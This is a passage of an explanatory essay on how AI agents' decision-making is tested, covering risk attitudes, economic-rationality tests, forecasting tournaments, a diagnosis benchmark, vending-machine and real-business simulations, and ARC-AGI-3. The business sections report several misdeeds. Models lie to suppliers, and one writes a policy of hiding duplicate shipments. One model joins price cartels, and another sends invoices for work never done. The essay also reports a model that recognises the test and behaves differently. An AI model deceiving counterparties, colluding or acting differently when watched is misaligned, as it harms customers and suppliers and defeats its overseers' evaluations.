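Suppose an agent can have 40 coins for certain or toss a fair coin for 100 coins or nothing. If it values every coin equally, so that u(x) = x, the sure amount is worth 40 and the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so it should toss. Another agent might value extra coins less the more it has, with u(x) = √x. For this agent the sure amount is worth √40, or about 6.3, and the toss is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so it should take the 40 coins. This agent is risk-averse and would accept as few as 25 coins in place of the toss.

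Both agents choose correctly by their own values. But an agent might also take the 40 coins for a bad reason, and tests can look for three kinds of fault:

| What the test scores | A fault in this example | How testers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The agent thinks it will win the toss only 30% of the time | Compare its stated probability with the facts |
| Consistency of preferences | It takes the 40 coins, then tosses when the same offer comes in other words | Repeat the choice in different forms |
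| Action | It works out that the toss is better for it and takes the 40 coins anyway | Compare its choice with its own probabilities and values |

A single choice can't distinguish these faults from one another, or from ordinary caution.

Caution by itself is a tendency rather than a lack of ability, so Burnell and colleagues leave willingness to take risks out of their list of faculties. A cautious agent can do the same calculation as a bold one but with a different utility function u. Testers can check its ability by telling it to win as many coins as possible on average. Taking the 40 coins is then a mistake, and an agent that switches to the toss was already able to make the bolder choice.

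An agent's attitude to risk can still lead it to defeat its own aims. If the offer comes 100 times, taking the sure coins every time yields 4,000. Tossing every time yields 5,000 on average, and less than 4,000 in only about 2% of cases. Even with u(x) = √x applied to the total, the tosses have an expected utility of about 70.6, compared with 63.2 for the sure coins. A cautious agent that considers each offer separately will refuse every toss and usually end up worse off by its own standard.

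### Tests of economic rationality

Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, surveyed the economic literature on rational choice and divided rational choice into many small elements, noting which ones depend on others. They tested 14 language models on these elements and turned the scores into a report card, using a rubric that the user supplies. Because the dependencies are recorded, a failure on one element can be traced to a failure on another that it depends on. However, two users with different rubrics could give the same model different grades, and the 14 models are long out of date.

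Preferences usually have no right answer, so economists test whether they are consistent. In a revealed-preference test, the agent spends a budget at several sets of prices, and testers infer its preferences from what it could have bought instead. Suppose an agent has 10 coins in each of two rounds:

| Round | Price of tea | Price of cake | What the agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other round's basket |
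|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 teas, 4 cakes | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 teas, 2 cakes | 10 | 8 |

In round 1 the agent chose 2 teas and 4 cakes when it could have had the other basket for 8 coins, so it seems to prefer 2 teas and 4 cakes. In round 2 it chose the other basket when it could have had 2 teas and 4 cakes for 8 coins. If more tea and cake are always better, no fixed preferences explain both purchases. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) builds on the economist Afriat's theorem that an agent's purchases fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy GARP.

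Economists measure the size of a violation by shrinking the budgets in the comparison until the contradiction disappears. Here it disappears when each budget counts as 8 coins instead of 10, which gives a consistency index of 0.8. Any agent that satisfies GARP scores 1, including one that spends everything on cake whatever the price, so a perfect score doesn't mean that an agent's preferences are sensible.

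*Revealed Rationality* pairs this test with one for probabilities, based on a theorem by de Finetti. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% chance to rain and 60% to no rain. It should be willing to pay 0.60 coins for a ticket that pays one coin if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays one coin if it doesn't. It would then spend 1.20 coins to get one back, whatever the weather. Testers can detect such incoherence without knowing the correct probabilities, but an agent that wrongly expects rain in the desert with 90% confidence could still pass.

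*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that language models look rational on such tests in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that results change with the prompt, the model and even the version. The survey also questions how well the theory applies to language models, since it assumes one agent with explicit budgets, while these tests treat the prompt as the budget and the model's text as the purchase. A low score may therefore mean that the model treated two prompts as different problems.

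*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applied six checks to several models. One tests for transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another tests whether adding an irrelevant option changes the choice between the others. The models were coherent about the economic content of a choice but less able to ignore features with no economic relevance.

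They also differed in their attitudes to risk. They generally wanted a higher average return in exchange for more risk, and a standard quadratic approximation described their choices fairly well. One common version is:

value = mean return − (a/2) × variance

A higher value of a means more caution. Suppose one fund returns 4% on average with a standard deviation of 5%, and another returns 7% with a standard deviation of 15%. With a = 2, the safer fund is worth 3.75% and the riskier one 4.75%. With a = 6, the values are 3.25% and 0.25%, so the safer fund becomes the better choice. The real models differed enough to change which portfolio they would choose. None of them is necessarily wrong, but a saver who lets a model choose a portfolio also accepts its level of risk aversion.

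Sensitivity to wording is a fault, because the same offer should get the same answer. Suppose the agent receives 100 coins and must either give back 60 or toss a coin to keep all 100 or none. The possible outcomes are the same as in the original offer, yet people often take more risk when a choice is described in terms of losses. The models in the semantic-bandit experiments similarly explored more when rewards were negative.

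### Probability judgement in forecasting

In most real decisions, the decision-maker has to estimate the odds. Forecasting tournaments test this ability by asking forecasters for probabilities and scoring them against what later happens.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, which are language models with software for research and forecasting. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It then combines the forecasts of the professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is its median. The bots' score on such a question is:

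100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57%. These are the average scores per question:

| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
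| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*) is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal. The spring result was also a statistical tie, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been clearly worse or slightly better.

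Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts probably cancelled out many of the bots' separate errors. But combining helps only if the bots are good, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Some of the bots' progress may come from their harnesses. GreeneiBot2, which won in the spring, ran several kinds of news and web research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus also enters its own simpler bots, which give a model a news summary and a fixed prompt. For the first time, none of these finished in the top ten. The tournament therefore measures research and averaging as well as a model's judgement.

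Whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters is still disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* counters that models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that conclusion and admits that the sample is small. But it is right that Metaculus questions are short-term, which limits how far the results apply to longer forecasts.

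Forecasters in these tournaments also mostly predict what will happen, while an agent making a decision needs to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action, which is the p(x | a) in the formula for expected utility. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, among the open problems. A bot could do well at Metaculus and still be bad at predicting the effects of its own actions.

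### Paying for evidence in medical diagnosis

Doctors have to decide which tests are worth their cost. Suppose a patient has either illness A, with a 60% chance, or illness B, with a 40% chance, and the right treatment is worth $1,000 and the wrong one is worth nothing. Treating for A without testing has an expected value of $600. A test that always distinguishes the two illnesses raises this to $1,000, so it is worth up to $400. A test that couldn't change the treatment is worth nothing here, however accurate it is.

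Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, simulated this problem for Microsoft using 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or an AI system starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can then ask about the patient's history and examination, order specific tests, or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file gives only the information requested.

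When a player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model invents a plausible result. Nori and colleagues had first tried answering "Not Available", but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Another model scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a four or five counts as correct because the treatment would be largely the same.

Each visit costs $300, with no extra charge for questions, and ends when the player orders a test. Asking more questions afterwards costs another $300. Software converts each test into a standard billing code and looks up its price in a large American health system's 2023 price list. So players do best to ask their questions before ordering expensive scans.

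Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play five roles. One lists the three likeliest illnesses and updates their probabilities, and another picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. The others challenge the leading diagnosis, look for cheaper alternatives, and check for errors. These are the results from 2025, when the system used OpenAI's o3:

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
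|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The most informative comparison is between o3 alone and MAI-DxO without a budget, which use the same model. MAI-DxO's accuracy was only 3.3 points higher, which could be chance, but its cost was 40% lower. So o3 could already diagnose most of these cases, and the harness mainly improved its choice of evidence. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

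The physicians in that experiment could not use search engines or other references. Those in Microsoft AI's October 2026 study could, but they still scored lower than MAI-DxO on the very hard cases, 36% to 83%. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians scored 47% and MAI-DxO scored 80%. Access to references probably explains some of the physicians' improvement over 2025.

The very hard cases favour a system with knowledge of every speciality, since generalist physicians would normally refer such patients to specialists. In the 2025 set, no patient was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often a system diagnoses an illness the patient doesn't have. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the newer study also relied on a simulation and on estimated costs, and did not establish any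 effect on patients. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

### Small errors over a simulated year

The physicians of 2025 made about 14 requests per case. Running a business takes thousands of decisions, and each one affects which options are available later. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into long "meltdown" loops about something irrelevant, from which they rarely recovered.

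These breakdowns showed no clear link to when the context filled up, so Petersson doubts that memory limits caused them. Agents may instead have acted on mistaken beliefs. In the Tower of Hanoi, one illegal move ruins the solution, but most business mistakes are recoverable if the agent notices them. Forgetting an order for a day loses a few sales, but an agent that wrongly believes an order has arrived will base its next decisions about stock, prices and spending on that belief, and each of those decisions can cause further mistakes.

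Small losses also compound when an agent reinvests its profits. An agent that starts with $500 and grows it by 20% a month would have about $4,460 after a year. At 15% a month it would have about $2,680, or 40% less. A single vending machine has limited space, so growth would slow, but paying slightly too much for stock early still leaves less to spend later.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the task longer and less predictable. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to grow its bank balance as much as possible. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, and moves goods from storage to the vending machine. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The harness provides notes and reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the simulation stops early if the agent doesn't pay the $2 daily fee for more than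 ten days in a row.

These are average final balances over five or six runs, including newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18.5 |
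| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.1 |

The best models now run the business for a whole year without the collapses of early 2025. Andon Labs found that they use their tools at a steady rate and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Small differences in the table mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5 is about $2,100.

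A low score doesn't always mean that a model is bad at business. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on an Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, although it is among the strongest models on general benchmarks. It recognised the test and recalled details of how the original paper modelled customer demand. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. If the suspicion caused this caution, the score partly measures how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and the model might do better or worse in a real shop. The small orders could equally come from general caution about risk, which would be a mistake here because only the final balance counts under the instructions.

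### Keeping a goal and respecting its limits

In the meltdowns of 2025, agents lost track of their goal. The newer models pursue it for the whole year, but some do so dishonestly. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts.

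An agent's notes can turn a single bad decision into a habit. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding them. Good memory makes the behaviour more persistent, because the agent will read the same instruction in later months.

Agents didn't need to be dishonest to score well. GPT-6 Astra made the most money, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Models from the same developer can also behave differently. In a version of the test where agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Honesty and willingness to collude are tendencies, like attitudes to risk, and a tester can't see them in the final balance.

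### Businesses with real customers

Agents have done much worse with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row.

Andon Labs ran a larger experiment from 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. They had bank accounts, web hosting, email and a way to take payments, but they could not contact strangers to sell to them. All 15 businesses lost money. These totals and averages come from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

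| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little, including only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking reflects restraint at least as much as business sense. The agents also had to find customers, whereas the vending machine simulation supplies the demand. And 77 hours is very little time for a new company to become profitable. Claude Fable 5.2 made almost all the sales, and a longer run would be needed to tell whether its extra spending would have paid off.

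## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games that need all three capacities

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games that require learning, reasoning and decision-making together. Starting a business requires the same combination, but the result also depends on customers, and luck matters much more. The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and its scoring follows his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The player has to act to get evidence, whereas the puzzles in its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, provide all the evidence from the start.

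The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, with 25 public, 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for an annual competition. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, physics and things that pursue goals.

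The prompt for AI systems begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and doesn't explain what winning requires. Human testers got the same prompt, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### One game from first screen to solution

The public game ls20 starts with a small block in a maze. Pressing a key moves the block one step and shortens a bar at the edge of the screen, so the bar probably shows how many moves remain. One corner of the screen contains a symbol, and a box in the maze contains a similar one. Moving the block into the box doesn't end the level. But when the block crosses a marker on the floor, the symbol in the corner rotates.

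The corner symbol is probably a key that has to match the box, which is the lock. If so, the player should keep crossing the marker until the symbol matches the box, then reach the box before the bar runs out. If the bar runs out, the player loses one of three lives. In later levels, other markers change the symbol's shape or colour, and the routes are so long that the player has to refill the bar on the way.

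Random key presses win the first level about once in 355 attempts. ARC Prize otherwise requires that random play win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but it accepts the higher rate here because the first level of each game serves as a tutorial. Six of the 13 people who tried ls20 solved all seven levels.

ARC Prize says the games test four components of intelligence. They correspond only loosely to the three capacities:

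| Component | Example in ls20 | Main capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Crossing the marker to see what it does | Decision-making |
| Modelling | Finding that the marker turns the symbol | Learning, through induction |
| Goal-setting | Guessing that the two symbols must match | Reasoning, through abduction |
| Planning and execution | Choosing a route that turns the symbol far enough and reaches the box in time | Reasoning and decision-making |

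A player also needs memory, because each level builds on the ones before. Memory isn't one of the four components, but Faisal lists it among the skills the benchmark tests.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people who were also playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each completed level:

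level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. An unfinished level scores zero. For an invented game with five levels, the calculation might look like this:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
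|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.46. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives the agent 43% for the game. The agent lost a third of the available score just by missing the last level. A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

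ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This saves money and hardly affects the score, since the agent could have earned at most 4% for that level.

ARC Prize changed two scoring rules in April 2026. The baseline for each level had been the second-best human result, which could be very hard to match if that player had made a lucky early choice. The baseline is now the median human result, or the slower of the two middle results when the number of players is even. ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so that a player who beats the baseline on most levels can make up for one poor level. Together the changes raised human and AI scores by about half a percentage point, far too little to explain the later gains.

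A score of 100% is a higher standard than matching the average person. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each game. In the published data for the 25 public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only two of 14 people solved bp35. The baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed to complete it. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

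### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. Newer models did no better at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores rose quickly from July.

ARC Prize now reports results for two kinds of harness. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A provider adapter uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. These are scores on the 55 games for testing companies' models:

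| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists most of the others. The standard-harness score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), but Faisal gives 81.2% instead. On either figure, Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but slightly lower with the adapters, so the choice of harness can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

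Only actions count toward the score, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $15 to $20 per game. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's standard run scored only 38.6% but cost more, $48,090, because it took more actions and each one required another call to the model.

### OpenAI's two settings

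OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on puzzle games. Its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at roughly one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 screens. In the game vc33, people need about 50 actions for the sixth level alone. By the end of a level that long, a model would have lost the screens from the start of the level and from all earlier levels.

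OpenAI replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old history, and kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next. It uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

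The weights were the same in both runs, so Sol's ability to draw inferences from the material it was given hadn't changed. Much of the low score came from the harness removing Sol's memory. This also impaired learning, because an agent can discover that the marker in ls20 turns the symbol only by comparing several screens and remembering what it was testing. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each setting, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

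Even with both settings, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and the cause of this gap is harder to identify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35% for the same model on the same public games. Their harness, Schema, makes the model write its theory of each game as a program and test it. They reran any game on which the model scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This raises the score somewhat but is unlikely to account for the full 57-point difference.

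So Sol could infer the rules of nearly all these games when the harness made it work systematically, but without the harness it often didn't. This resembles the knowing-doing gap, except that the missing step was checking a theory instead of acting on one. The harness supplied that step, so its designers deserve part of the credit for the 95%.

Perception is another possible cause, since people see a picture while the models receive a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, governs scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had argued at launch that perception was not the limit, because a harness from Duke University had raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87. That is good evidence for tr87, but the same harness left the model at 0% on another game, bp35. Perception can hardly be a serious obstacle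 for the models that now score close to 100%, but it may still limit smaller models.

### Which harness is the fair test

ARC Prize intended the official leaderboard to use no special harness. It argued that a truly general system wouldn't need help designed for a particular task, and that scores obtained with a tailored harness partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built it. The Duke results support this, since the researchers had developed their harness on three public games and its success on other games was extremely uneven.

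According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's published experiment by saying that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. With adapters, a difference between two models' scores may come from one company's better method of summarising history.

OpenAI answers the objection about tailored help by saying that its two settings contain nothing about these games. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its customers use them that way. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked such features. If it had, the standard setup wasn't equally suitable for every model.

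The adapter is the fairer test of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, because it lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as human testers did. The standard harness tests whether a model can write notes good enough to continue from. This skill is useful for agents that run for weeks, but a model can be poor at it and still learn and reason well. The standard harness is still the more controlled comparison between companies, as long as readers don't take a low score as proof that a model can't learn.

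GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings suggest that much of its work in the standard harness went into recovering lost information. Its score there rose by 24 points between medium and maximum effort, but with the adapter, more effort made almost no difference. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so a fuller record of the game may have mattered as much as the preserved reasoning.

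Constantin also reports that, on games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter. She rightly criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Her headline is overstated, however. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of help in July, and Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones. So Astra played much better than Sol with or without the adapter.

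### Astra's notes on the rules

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It started with no more information than a person, so it must have learned from fewer moves, planned better routes, or both. ARC Prize doesn't separate the two. The median includes only people who completed each level, so most testers would probably have done worse than this median on the hardest levels.

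ARC Prize also highlights how Astra described the games to itself. It turned them into compact symbolic world models, with logical rules for the mechanics, and invented a shorthand to track the current state. An example from the game s5i5, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". It records the level, the orientation of a central hub and the lengths of the moving parts. Astra also noted what each control did.

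For ls20, such notes might record that crossing the marker turns the key by 90 degrees, that the key is 180 degrees away from matching the lock, and that 20 moves remain. Before it presses anything, the model can then work out that it must cross the marker twice and check whether the route fits within those moves. Schema made other models write such rules as programs, while Astra did something similar without a harness that required it.

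The notes probably help, since they keep the essential facts in far less space than the original screens. But ARC Prize's observation doesn't establish that the notes caused the high score, because Astra may write good notes as a result of already understanding the game. A direct test would be to remove or corrupt the notes and measure how much worse Astra plays.

### Marcus's question about robustness

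Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models. He considers Astra's notes a vindication and calls the system impressive. But he writes that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and calls this "THE key question". He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer.

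The games take place in much simpler settings than most work does. The whole state usually fits on one small screen, nothing changes while the player thinks, and the game shows when a level is complete. A few symbols and rules can describe such a world almost perfectly. The rules that govern a customer's decisions would be far harder to write down, and an agent might wait months to find out that one of its rules was wrong.

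GPT-6 Astra also won most of the text games of DiG-bench in a basic harness, so its ability isn't limited to coloured grids. But GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, made no sales in Andon Labs' test with real businesses. The test was short and is weak evidence about world models in particular, but its result is consistent with Marcus's prediction.

Another doubt is whether models have already trained on similar tasks. ARC Prize believes leading models had trained on a great deal of material resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the benchmarks' numerical colour codes in its reasoning, although neither the codes nor the benchmark appeared in its prompt. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of new games with the same screen and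 controls and train a model on them.

A model with that training would have less to learn from each unfamiliar game, and by Chollet's definition its high score would be weaker evidence of intelligence. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't rule out that it was trained this way. The training could also teach habits that are useful elsewhere, such as testing one guess at a time, but only tests in other formats would show whether it had.

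### Systems that run offline

In ARC Prize's annual Kaggle competition, entrants may design a system specifically for these games, but it has to run without internet access on limited hardware, so it can't call a leading company's model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, in results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The $700,000 grand prize for the benchmark remains unclaimed.

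Tufa Labs had also won a preview competition in the summer of 2025, with 12.58% on three hidden games. ARC Prize describes that system as a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. It worked mainly by efficient search, which might turn up a winning combination. By June 2026 the company had changed its approach. Its entry "The Duck", which won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, used a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code.

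*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring entry in detail. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, a score that may not be comparable with the winning one. It runs a compressed version of an open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, and has nine hours to play all the games.

The agent tests its ideas about a game in short batches of moves. It then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read after its context has filled up. It learns during play only through its context and these files, without training any weights on the test games. It also has no separately trained strategy for exploring.

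The winning paper in the competition's research track was also about memory. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. The approach resembles the Duke harness, which Fox also helped to build. A searchable record keeps what the original official harness deleted and what a summary would leave out, but the model has to search for the right things.

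Other entries scored much lower. The system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, for example, scored 16.53 on the hidden games under the same nine-hour limit. So an offline system can learn many unfamiliar games, but only with a lot of engineering around the model. Claude Fable 5.2, run in the standard harness with no software designed for the games, did better than the competition's winner, though on different games.

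Leading models score at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes well between them in that setup. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

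## Systems strong in one capacity and weak in another

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but made no sales when it ran five real businesses. A contrast like this does not by itself show that learning, reasoning and decision-making are separate abilities, because scores on two tests can differ for many other reasons. Psychologists who study brain injuries have the same problem. When someone loses one ability but keeps another, they call it a "dissociation" and treat it as evidence that the two abilities are separate. In a famous case, a man who could form no new memories of events still got better each day at tracing a star in a mirror.

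### What a convincing dissociation needs

Suppose two systems take a learning test and a reasoning test:

| System | Learning test | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 60% |

If a tester had results only from System A, its low learning score might just mean that the learning test is harder. The tester could check by giving both tests to many other systems, or to people. If most of them score about the same on both, A's gap is unusual and needs another explanation.

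System B provides better evidence. If scores on both tests rose with a single ability, System A, which beats B on reasoning, would also beat B on learning. It doesn't, so a single ability can't explain the results, however hard either test is. Psychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation.

Even when two systems show opposite strengths, the cause can be trivial. System A may score lower on the learning test because its harness deleted its history, or system B may score higher because it saw the problems in training. The gaps also have to be larger than chance would produce. A convincing dissociation therefore needs tests of comparable difficulty, the same harness throughout, problems absent from the training data and, ideally, two systems with opposite profiles.

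One leading model can outscore another in one subject and trail it in a second. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. That three-point gap is small on this index, and sources differ on Fable 5.1's overall score, which Lee gives as 164 and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives as 166. The scores are also for subjects rather than for capacities such as learning or reasoning.

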